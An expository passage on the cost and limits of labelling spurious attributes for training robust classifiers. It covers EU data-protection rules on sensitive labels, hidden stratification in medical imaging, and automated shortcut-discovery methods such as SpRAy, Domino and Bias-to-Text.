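Blond men are 0.85% of CelebA's training images. Finding 100 of them at random means checking about 11,700 photographs, give or take 1,200. Checking only the photographs already labelled blond, 5.7% of which show men, reduces the number to about 1,750. At 12 seconds per photograph, the work takes 6 hours instead of 39.

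Searching within one class reduces the number of examples to label by a factor of one divided by the class's share of the data. Blond people are 14.9% of CelebA's training set, so the factor is 6.7. If each class had half the data, the factor would be only 2. Searching is not enough when the training set has too few examples. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a developer who wanted 100 would have to collect new pictures.

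Developers can also limit checking to photographs labelled as belonging to the rare group. Suppose an annotator misjudges gender in 2% of the 1,750 photographs of blond people, which show 1,650 women and 100 men. About 33 women and 98 men would be recorded as men, so a quarter of those 131 labels would be wrong. The cheapest remedy is to have a second person check only these 131 photographs. This adds 7% to the number of judgements and, if the second person errs independently at the same rate, removes nearly all the women from the group. Checking every photograph would double the labelling cost and recover only about two more men.

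Developers can shorten the search further with a model that picks out likely members. If half of its suggestions are right, they need to check only 200 photographs to find 100 blond men. Borkan and colleagues preselected some of their comments this way. But the model finds members that resemble those it was trained on. If it misses blond men with long hair, the sample will leave them out, and accuracy measured on that sample won't apply to them.

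### Legal limits on sensitive attributes

Some attributes are easy to name but legally difficult to label. In the European Union, the main restriction is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. An annotator who records the ethnic origin of people in photographs produces such data.

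Article 9's list does not include sex or age, so gender labels like those in CelebA would normally fall outside it. The GDPR's general rules on personal data would still apply.

A developer can still process the data if the person has given explicit consent or has manifestly made the data public. The ban also has exceptions for scientific research and substantial public interest, but both require a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards for the people concerned.

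The EU's AI Act of 2024 supplied such a basis for work on bias. Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk AI systems (the organisations that develop them or put them on the market) to process sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of its text.

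Article 4a keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems. It extends it to deployers, the organisations that use such systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. For this second set of users, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone must meet six conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.
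- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, including by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- The developer's records explain why processing the data was strictly necessary.

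On a plain reading, the ban on access by other parties prevents a developer from sending photographs to a crowdsourcing platform for ethnicity labels, or from publishing the labels as a benchmark. The deletion rule means that a developer who retrains the model two years later may have to collect the labels again. The necessity test could also become harder to pass as other methods improve, because a developer who can correct a model well enough without sensitive labels would find it hard to argue that they are strictly necessary.

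Article 4a removes one legal obstacle for developers who want to look for bias and can obtain the data they need. It doesn't oblige the newly included organisations to look for bias, or anyone to reveal their ethnicity or religion to a developer.

### The dispute over collecting sensitive data

The strongest reason for collecting these labels is that discrimination is hard to measure without them. A developer who doesn't know anyone's ethnicity can't compare a system's accuracy between ethnic groups. In its reasons for Article 4a, the European Union calls detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest. It gives the example of tools that score applicants for public permits or licences, where bias can keep some groups from public services. It also notes that bias can come from the way a deployer uses a system and can occur in systems outside the high-risk category, neither of which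 the old rule covered.

Opponents object that a measure meant to prevent discrimination creates more of the data that make discrimination possible. A list of people's religions or disabilities can leak, or someone can use it for another purpose. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that civil-society groups opposed the wider permission because it would expand data collection and could harm fundamental rights. A European Disability Forum briefing (EDF, 2026) also treats the change as problematic, although disabled people are among those the permission is supposed to protect.

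The EU's two data-protection bodies took a middle position in their joint opinion of January 2026. They recommended keeping the strict-necessity standard for such processing, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review's summary. National governments then put that standard back into the draft, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, and it is in the final text. Caroli concludes that the new rule still gives more weight to correcting bias and less to data protection than the original AI Act did.

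The strength of the public-interest argument depends partly on how many people's data a developer wants, so the argument is much stronger for a small test set than for a fully labelled training set. If a model is right about 80% of the time for some group, a random sample of about 250 members is enough to estimate its accuracy for that group to within five percentage points. Group DRO would need the sensitive attribute of every person in the training set, which could be hundreds of thousands of people.

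The GDPR itself may also change. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (22 October 2026), White reports that member states had agreed their position on a separate set of amendments, including new safeguards that would allow sensitive data in AI training. These were still proposals, because the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position. They may not help with attribute labels. The European Commission's proposed exception, as described by the Council of the EU, applies only when a developer isn't trying to process sensitive data but some remains in the dataset anyway, whereas a developer who labels ethnicity is trying to process it.

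### People who don't answer, and privacy during training

People can refuse or ignore a lawful request for sensitive data, and those who do may differ from those who agree. Suppose half the members of a group consent, and the model is right for 90% of them. If the developer knows nothing about the other half, accuracy for the whole group could be anywhere from 45%, if the model is wrong for all of them, to 95%, if it is right for all of them. Labelling more examples from people who agreed would make the 90% estimate more precise but would leave that range almost unchanged.

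If annotators guessed the attribute of people who refused to disclose it, for example from a photograph or a name, they would override the refusal. They would also record how a person appears to a stranger, which can differ from the ethnicity or religion the person would have given.

Stronger privacy protection might persuade more people to take part. The standard technical approach is differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, combine it with worst-group training. If *M* is the training procedure, their definition requires that for any set of possible results *O*,

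$$P(M(D) \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in O) + \delta$$

where *D* and *D*′ are two datasets that differ in one example, and ε and δ are small. Swapping one person's data for another's then barely changes the probability of any result, so the finished model reveals little about either person.

This protection covers a person's features and class but not the attribute, meaning their group membership, because the definition requires the replacement to come from the same group, as Cairney-Leeming and colleagues note. Their method also needs a group label on every training example, so it reduces one risk of using sensitive data without reducing how much the developer has to collect.

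Differential privacy also conflicts with the purpose of worst-group training. To keep any single person from having much influence, the usual procedure caps each example's contribution to an update at a fixed maximum. This cap may cancel the extra weight that a method gives to waterbirds on land. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues address this by drawing more examples from groups with high losses and adjusting the cap for each group. They report substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, with no loss of average accuracy. But a group's possible influence still shrinks with its size, and they warn that the updates from an extremely small group can be overwhelmed by those from other groups.

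### Information that isn't in the example

An annotator can label an attribute only if the example shows it. In CivilComments, raters could record whether a comment mentions Muslims because that information is in the text. A developer who wanted to know whether the model treats comments by Muslim authors worse would need to know each author's religion, which most comments don't reveal. Adding raters would not help, because they would also have to guess.

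Technical details can be missing in the same way. The scanner model or the hospital may correlate with a diagnosis in the training data, and a network may pick up faint traces of either that people can't see. If nobody stored the detail with the image, labellers can recover it only from other records. If no such records exist, they can't label the attribute.

Medical records and images are imperfect substitutes for each other as sources of labels. Cheplygina and colleagues compared several sets of disease labels for the same US chest X-rays. One set came from software that read the written reports, and others came from experts who looked at the images. For pneumonia, agreement ranged from none to slight. The researchers suggest this is because doctors need clinical information beyond the X-ray to diagnose pneumonia. Agreement was just as low for several other findings, including emphysema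 and fibrosis, although some comparisons involved few images.

Pneumonia was a class in that dataset, but the same problem arises if it is the spurious attribute in another task. Paying for a second radiologist would expose the problem by showing disagreements that a single set of labels can't, but it wouldn't solve it, since both radiologists would be looking at the same incomplete evidence.

### Attributes without clear categories

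Group methods need each example to belong to a definite group, but many attributes, such as age, skin tone and image brightness, vary continuously. If a developer splits people at age 40, a 41-year-old shares a group with an 80-year-old but not with a 39-year-old. The older group's average can then hide failures on people over 75.

Narrower categories reveal more but make the measurement noisier. If a model that is right 80% of the time at every age is tested on 1,000 people in two equal age groups, the lower of the two accuracies will be about 79% on average. With twenty groups of 50, the lowest will be about 69%. The ten-point difference comes entirely from taking the minimum of more and smaller samples, so a developer who acted on it would be correcting a bias that doesn't exist.

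Other attributes have categories that people dispute. CelebA records gender with two values, while CivilComments lists male, female, transgender and other gender. The second list does not simply subdivide the first, since a transgender man could belong under both male and transgender. The choice of categories determines which failures the developer can see. With only two values, for example, nobody can measure accuracy for transgender people separately.

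Disagreement among annotators raises a similar problem. The identity scores in CivilComments are fractions, so someone has to choose a cut-off before training. A comment that four raters in ten think refers to a religion belongs to that group at a cut-off of 0.4 but not at 0.5. Cheplygina and colleagues kept only images about which both annotators were certain, which removed 166 of the 3,709 US X-rays, or 4.5%. The remaining labels are cleaner, but if images with faint or partly hidden drains were discarded more often, the labelled set under-represents the cases in which a classifier's use of the drain would be hardest to notice.

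## What if nobody knows which attribute to label?

The cost estimates so far assume that the developer knows which attribute to label. In Waterbirds the attribute is known because the researchers put the spurious correlation into the pictures. In ordinary data, a classifier can rely on an attribute for years before anyone notices, and until then nobody can ask annotators to record it.

### Three overlooked attributes

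In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. The network had evidently learned to detect the drain, which is a treatment for pneumothorax. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they showed a drain.

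The area under the curve (AUC), which compares pairs of X-rays, one with the disease and one without, was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without, and 0.87 for all cases together. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure should be about 0.91 rather than 0.87 if both subgroups were compared with the same healthy X-rays. The gap between the subgroups is still large, and performance is worse for the patients who more urgently need a diagnosis, because those with a drain are already being treated and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

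In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues suspected that a network might recognise which hospital an X-ray came from and use that hospital's pneumonia rate as a clue. In their data, 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a network on X-rays from both sources, then tested it on new X-rays from each and on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

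| Test X-rays | AUC for pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The pooled score is higher than the score at either hospital because it includes comparisons between hospitals. In about 73% of the possible pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A rule that scores X-rays only by hospital ranks all of these pairs correctly, and Zech and colleagues found that it reaches an AUC of 0.861. Within one hospital the rule does no better than chance, so the separate scores better measure how well the network detects pneumonia.

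The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions also indicated the source. The researchers then varied the pneumonia rates while keeping the number of patients from each hospital equal. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the pattern supports the original suspicion.

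Heatmaps revealed the third attribute, a copyright tag on photographs of horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that summarises small patches of a picture. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, the two did almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse pictures ahead of others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

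The heatmaps, which mark the pixels that contribute most to a decision, showed that the network used the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier used the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, this classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These tests on single pictures prove that the classifier used the tag, but they don't show how far its accuracy across all the horse pictures would fall without the tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures were collected automatically from the photo site Flickr, and neither the organisers of the benchmark nor its users noticed the tags for many years.

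### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

Developers usually make a test set by randomly setting aside part of their data. The spurious correlation is then equally strong in the training and test data, so a classifier that relies on it does well on both. A larger test set from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading accuracy.

Data from elsewhere help if the correlation is different there. The Indiana X-rays exposed the model's reliance on hospital markers, but they might not have exposed a reliance on chest drains, since doctors in Indiana use drains too. Zech and colleagues warn that a model using such a cue may do well at every hospital and still be of little use. In an emergency department, where new patients don't have a drain yet, the relevant AUC is closer to 0.77 than to 0.87.

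Breaking the results down by recorded attributes, such as age and sex, doesn't solve the problem either. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this standard check misses failures caused by image features that nobody entered in the clinical records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that important failures don't always correspond to the information available to developers.

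A test set without the correlation can reveal a failure, but someone still has to work out the cause. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, while none of the validation pictures of cartons do. The image classifier ResNet-50 is right on 76.1% of all validation pictures but only 48% of the cartons. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) traced this gap to the watermark in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. When they added a similar watermark to every validation picture, ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points and its overall accuracy fell to 49.4%.

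### When the data cannot settle the question

Better tests and more careful inspection would have exposed all of these attributes sooner. There is also a limit that no amount of data removes. Suppose a training set contains coloured digits in two classes, and in each class 100 pictures divide up as follows:

| | Colour matches the class | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape matches the class** | 64 | 16 |
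| **Shape does not match** | 16 | 4 |

Shape and colour each match the class in 80 pictures, so swapping the words "shape" and "colour" would leave the table unchanged. One researcher may want a classifier that uses shape, and another may want one that uses colour, but both would train on the same data. An algorithm that classified colour as spurious from these data would be right for the first researcher and wrong for the second. A network might still rely on colour because it is easier to learn, but it would do so whichever researcher trained it.

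The two features don't even have to be equally predictive. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example in which shape matches the class 75% of the time and colour 85%. Two different processes could produce these data:

- Shape determines the class, with 25% random errors. The class then influences the colour, which matches it 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
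- Colour determines the class, with 15% random errors. The class then influences the shape, which matches it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

When the halves are mixed, the two datasets are identical. In each, shape and colour both match the class in 63.75% of cases, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Keeping the halves apart makes the difference obvious, because the real feature has the same relation to the class in both halves and the spurious one doesn't.

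Lin and colleagues call such parts of the data environments. They tested several methods on both versions of the task, using test pictures in which the spurious feature matched the class only 10% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to find features whose relation to the class is the same in every environment. They gave it the environment label of each training picture. EIIL estimates the environments from a standard model's mistakes. LfF gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong.

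| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy when shape is real | Test accuracy when colour is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Without the environments, each method did well on one version and badly on the other. EIIL succeeded only when the real feature was shape rather than colour, so it is not a general solution.

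The general result assumes that the data come from several environments and that nobody has recorded which environment each example came from. It also assumes that the class depends on real features plus independent noise, that a feature is spurious if it isn't a direct cause of the class, and that the algorithm sees only the inputs and their classes. Judging by their notation, Lin and colleagues also require the spurious features to be related to the class. They prove that, for any such data, another process could produce exactly the same data with at least one of the spurious features being real.

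Methods without attribute labels can still work, but they depend on an assumption that the inputs and classes alone cannot confirm, for instance that a network learns the spurious attribute first. The result doesn't apply to people who know more than the data contain. The radiologist knew that a drain is a treatment and not a sign of disease. Developers supply the same kind of knowledge when they choose an attribute to label, because they are specifying which feature should not count.

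### Extra information that escapes the result

Lin and colleagues show that a further variable *Z*, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph, can take the place of recorded environments. An algorithm can use it to split the data into parts and look for features whose relation to the class changes between them. Let ρ(*Z*) be such a split, *X*<sub>v</sub> the real features and *X*<sub>s</sub> any one of the spurious features. *H*(*Y* | *X*) stands for the uncertainty about the class *Y* that remains once *X* is known. The variable must meet two conditions:

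$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)\ \text{ for every } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0\ \text{ for some } \rho$$

The first condition means that *Z* must not help to predict the class once the real features are known. Otherwise the method may discard a real feature. The second means that for each spurious feature, some split must change its relation to the class. In the example where shape is the real feature, 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the class remain once colour is known, and also knowing the half reduces this to 0.595 bits. This small reduction is enough, because the condition only requires it to be above zero.

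Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further technical assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for their method to find the real features. Their main proof covers choosing among separate, already measured features, and they have no guarantee for features a deep network computes from an image. They also prove that an algorithm can't get around the requirement by freely assigning each training example to an environment, because the assignment can then depend on the class and break the first condition.

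Suitable variables can be hard to recognise. For the pneumonia X-rays, the hospital's name violates the first condition, even though it seems an obvious choice. The labelling software for Mount Sinai counted reports as positive even if they mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so the same lungs could get different labels at different hospitals.

The extra information is not always free, either. In a test on CelebA, models had to recognise smiling faces, with gender as the spurious attribute. Lin and colleagues' method used no gender labels but did use labels for seven other attributes, including age, glasses and blond hair. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 47.6% for standard training and 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. With only one of the seven attributes, it did no better than standard training. If a developer knew that gender was the spurious attribute and had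 to pay for labels, labelling gender would be cheaper than labelling the other seven attributes.

Location is a more convincing example of information that is easy to get, since satellite images come with coordinates. The method used the coordinates to classify land cover in Africa after training on other continents, and reached 66.1% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for standard training. EIIL reached 64.8% without extra information, so the coordinates may have added little here.

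### Correcting one shortcut can expose another

Finding one spurious attribute doesn't mean there are no others. Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting cars onto backgrounds and placing a second object beside each car. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. A model can rely on two spurious attributes, also called shortcuts. One is the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and the other is the object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

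Each shortcut matches the class in 95% of the training pictures, independently of the other. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. According to the appendix to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), the training set has 8,000 pictures, so only about 20 show a car with both an unusual background and an unusual object.

Worst-group accuracy usually reflects the smallest group, where both the background and the object are unusual, so it can hide a shift from one shortcut to the other. Li and colleagues therefore measured how far accuracy falls when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are. They tested methods that use attribute labels, such as Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, and others that infer the labels or alter the pictures. Many of the methods reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased it on the other.

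Their ImageNet results include a possible example. Training on pictures with altered textures is meant to make a network rely less on texture. For ResNet-50, it also increased the watermark's effect on cartons, from a gain of 40 points to 52. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference amounts to six pictures. The watermark's effect on overall accuracy also shrank.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how such side effects can arise, using a simplified linear model. Each cue has a strength *s*, and all of them vote on the class. If the real cue is correct, the model classifies the picture correctly when

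$$s_{\text{real}} + \sum_{\text{matching}} s_j - \sum_{\text{conflicting}} s_j > 0$$

where the sums include only the shortcuts that training has not neutralised. Alavi neutralises a shortcut by editing the training pictures so that it matches the class at random. In one version of the model, a cue that matches the class with probability *p* has strength ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose that the car has a strength of 2, the background 2.5 and the object 1, which correspond to matching the class 88%, 92% and 73% of the time. The votes then add up as follows, with a negative total meaning a wrong answer:

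| Test pictures | No correction | Object neutralised | Background neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background, usual object | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Unusual background, usual object | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Usual background, unusual object | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Unusual background, unusual object | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Neutralising the object makes the model fail on pictures with an unusual background and a usual object. The model gives the background the same weight as before, but without the object's contribution, the car no longer outweighs it. A larger drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds therefore does not prove that a model has come to rely more on the background, although this may also happen in real networks.

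Alavi tested the theory on simulated data, where 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred after complete correction, and reports the same pattern in deep networks. But only 35% occurred when half of the simulated training examples were edited, so the rule describes partial correction poorly.

One shortcut can also make another harder to detect. *MiMu* (2025) combined backgrounds with watermarks of varying size and position. A model trained with both shortcuts usually did better than one trained with only the background and worse than one trained with only the watermark, so its overall accuracy would not show how many shortcuts it had learned. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found a second shortcut even in Waterbirds, where most pictures show landbirds, so a model can do better by favouring that class. The paper's measure for detecting shortcuts can miss one that a network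 learns later than another.

### Why known attributes are still worth labelling

It is still useful to label the attributes that people do know about. Once the radiologist had labelled the drains, it was clear that the network did badly on untreated patients, whatever other shortcuts it used. A small number of labels can also be enough. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 and had a radiologist label the type of each of the 643 fractures in its test data. The detector found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The second figure is imprecise because there were only 38 subtle fractures, but without the labels nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

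Alavi's model supports the same conclusion for training. Neutralising another shortcut never lowers the worst group's accuracy, provided the groups cover every combination of shortcuts. Finding every shortcut is also unnecessary, because the model gets every group right once the real cue is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined, as in the last column of the table above.

The benefit depends on which attribute the developer knows. Suppose the developer of the car classifier has labels only for the object, and balances the groups so that the object matches the class half the time. In Alavi's model, this has the same effect as editing the pictures. Among test pictures in which the car itself is a reliable cue, accuracy was 100% with usual objects and 92% with unusual ones before the correction, and 92% for both afterwards. The gap closes only because the model now fails on pictures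 with usual objects and unusual backgrounds, and no group becomes more accurate.

Comparing each group's accuracy before and after the correction would show the eight-point loss, whereas looking only at the gap would make the correction seem successful. A review of the new mistakes, like the radiologist's, could then show that the misclassified examples all have unusual backgrounds.

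## Can software find the attribute and write the labels?

The radiologist who discovered the chest-drain problem looked through a network's mistakes for a common pattern, then labelled cases by whether they fitted it. Researchers have tried to automate both steps. Some methods cluster a model's explanations or errors and leave a person to work out what the examples in each cluster share. Others use a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to suggest attributes in words and then label every example.

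Clustering alone can't show which patterns are spurious, because the inputs and classes don't contain that information. A vision-language model may provide some of it, because it was trained on other data, perhaps including text that explains what a chest drain is for.

### Clustering a model's explanations

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts large numbers of heatmaps so that nobody has to inspect them one at a time. The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's score for a class and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. If three neurons contributed 6, 3 and 1 to a score of 10, they receive those amounts. The technique then divides each neuron's share among the neurons before it, and continues until every pixel has a share. These pixel shares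 add up to the original score.

SpRAy then works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every example and shrink it to a coarser grid.
2. Measure how similar each heatmap is to its nearest neighbours.
3. Use these similarities to give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, so that similar heatmaps lie close together.
4. Group the heatmaps into clusters, either with a clustering program or by drawing boundaries on a two-dimensional plot.
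5. Look at examples from each cluster, decide what the network is using there, and give every example in the cluster the matching attribute label.

For two neighbouring heatmaps *h*<sub>i</sub> and *h*<sub>j</sub>, a common measure of similarity is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, heatmaps one unit apart have a similarity of 0.61 and those three units apart 0.01. The similarity of heatmaps that aren't neighbours is set at zero. If *S* is the table of all similarities and *D* is a diagonal matrix of its row sums, the coordinates come from the eigenvectors of

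$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

that have the smallest eigenvalues. If the heatmaps formed three groups with no links between them, exactly three eigenvalues would be zero. A jump after the third eigenvalue therefore suggests three clusters.

Clustering heatmaps can reveal more than clustering the inputs. When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to recordings of two Atari games, phases of play were more clearly separated in the heatmaps than in the game frames. But someone still has to look at each cluster to name it. To make this easier, Lapuschkin and colleagues plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) drew such plots from the coordinates in step 3 instead of from the heatmaps. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) averaged the heatmaps of each group of brain scans to show which regions the classifier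 used.

### Clustering a model's errors

Slice discovery starts from mistakes instead of heatmaps. A slice is a set of examples that share some attribute, and the aim is to find slices on which the model does badly and which a person can recognise as one thing, such as collapsed lungs without a drain. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. Convert each example into a vector, using a model trained on inputs paired with text. For photographs this can be CLIP, which gives a picture and a phrase similar vectors if they have similar meanings.
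2. Fit clusters to the vectors, the true classes and the classifier's predictions together, so that a cluster holds examples that look alike and on which the classifier makes similar errors.
3. Describe each cluster with text whose vector lies close to it.

Domino was tested on 1,235 problems with a known answer, built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some problems the slice was rare in the training data, in others it broke a correlation, and in others it had many wrong class labels. Domino found the right slice in 36% of the problems, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. It produced the slice's exact name in 35% of the problems.

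A method can also do well on this test without labelling the whole dataset correctly. Eyuboglu and colleagues took the ten examples that most clearly belonged to each discovered slice and counted how many were in the true slice, so a method could get all ten right and still mislabel most of the rest. But some apparent failures may have been real discoveries, because a trained model can do badly on slices that nobody planned. The researchers therefore also used simulated predictions, with the errors outside the planned slice spread at random.

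### Naming attributes in words

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, put language first. Their method, Bias-to-Text, has four steps:

1. Collect the validation images of a class that the classifier gets wrong, and generate a caption for each.
2. Extract the keywords that recur in the captions.
3. Use CLIP to score each keyword by how much better it matches the wrongly classified images than the correctly classified ones.
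4. Turn the high-scoring keywords into phrases such as "a photo of a bird in the forest", and label every image with the phrase it matches best.

If sim(*a*, *D*) is the average similarity between keyword *a* and the images in set *D*, the score is

$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

Words such as "bird" and "species" appear in captions of both kinds of image, so they score close to zero. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85, and the more a picture resembled bamboo, the more often the classifier was wrong. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and how well the classifier did on images resembling it. The correlation is weak support for the score, because the score and the measure of performance both come from comparing the same CLIP similarities between right and wrong answers.

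The attributes the method found are better evidence. It recovered "man" for blond people in CelebA and "forest" for waterbirds. On Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from countries with different incomes, it linked wardrobes the classifier missed to "cave", because the wardrobes in poorer homes often stood in dark rooms. In ImageNet, it linked ants mistaken for bees to "flower". Its labels also identified blond men and waterbirds on land much more accurately than those from Domino and two other methods, and Kim and colleagues describe its labels as near-optimal.

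Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, captioned every training image instead of only the mistakes. Their method, Learning beyond Classes, treats each noun and adjective that occurs at least ten times as a possible attribute. It then measures how much the classifier's accuracy on a class depends on the attribute:

$$\gamma(a, c) = \tanh\left|\ln\frac{\text{accuracy on class } c \text{ with } a}{\text{accuracy on class } c \text{ without } a}\right|$$

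The score is zero if a classifier is equally accurate on pictures with and without the attribute. If it recognises 90% of waterbirds in pictures with water and 45% in pictures without it, the score is 0.6. For landbirds in the Waterbirds dataset, the ten highest-scoring words included "pool", "boat", "pond" and "beach", but also "frisbee" and "body". For waterbirds, they included "forest" and "tree", as well as "front", "middle" and "photo".

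No one has to choose among these words. The method represents each image by its attribute scores, sorts the images into three clusters, and trains the network on balanced samples to predict the combination of class and cluster. It then recomputes the scores and repeats, in case the network has begun to rely on something else. Worst-group accuracy was 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.2% on CelebA, compared with 66.4% and 45.7% for standard training and 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO with full labels. Zheng and colleagues used no attribute labels to train the network or to choose when to stop, but they did compare different numbers of clusters by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

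The score uses accuracy on the training set, so if a network classifies every training image correctly, both accuracies are 100% and every attribute scores zero. A developer with such a network would have to compute the score on held-out images.

### SpRAy with eight minority examples

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether SpRAy's labels are good enough to correct a classifier when data are scarce. They used five image collections:

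- Squares: synthetic pictures of a dark or bright red square, with background brightness as the spurious attribute.
- CelebA Smiling: faces with an added watermark, which is usually bolder on smiling faces.
- CelebA Blond: faces sorted by hair colour, with gender as the spurious attribute.
- Camelyon17: healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals, whose images have different colour casts.
- Follicles: ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with size as the spurious attribute.

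Each of the first four datasets has two constructed versions of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class have that class's usual attribute value, so both classes have a minority group. In the asymmetric version, one class is evenly split and the other is split 98% to 2%, so there is one minority group. Every minority group has 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles, a natural dataset of 1,507 images, is less extreme, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

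The table gives the share of images in each SpRAy group that really belonged there.

| Dataset | Minority groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100.0%, 81.8% | 100.0%, 99.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100.0% | 99.2%, 98.4%, 99.8% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 20.0%, 58.3% | 99.1%, 99.4% |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | no usable labels | no usable labels |
| CelebA Blond, both versions | no usable labels | no usable labels |
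| Camelyon17, symmetric | 72.7% (one class only) | 99.6% (one class only) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8% | 71.3%, 64.5%, 99.8% |
| Follicles | 76.1%, 63.4% | 87.3%, 96.5% |

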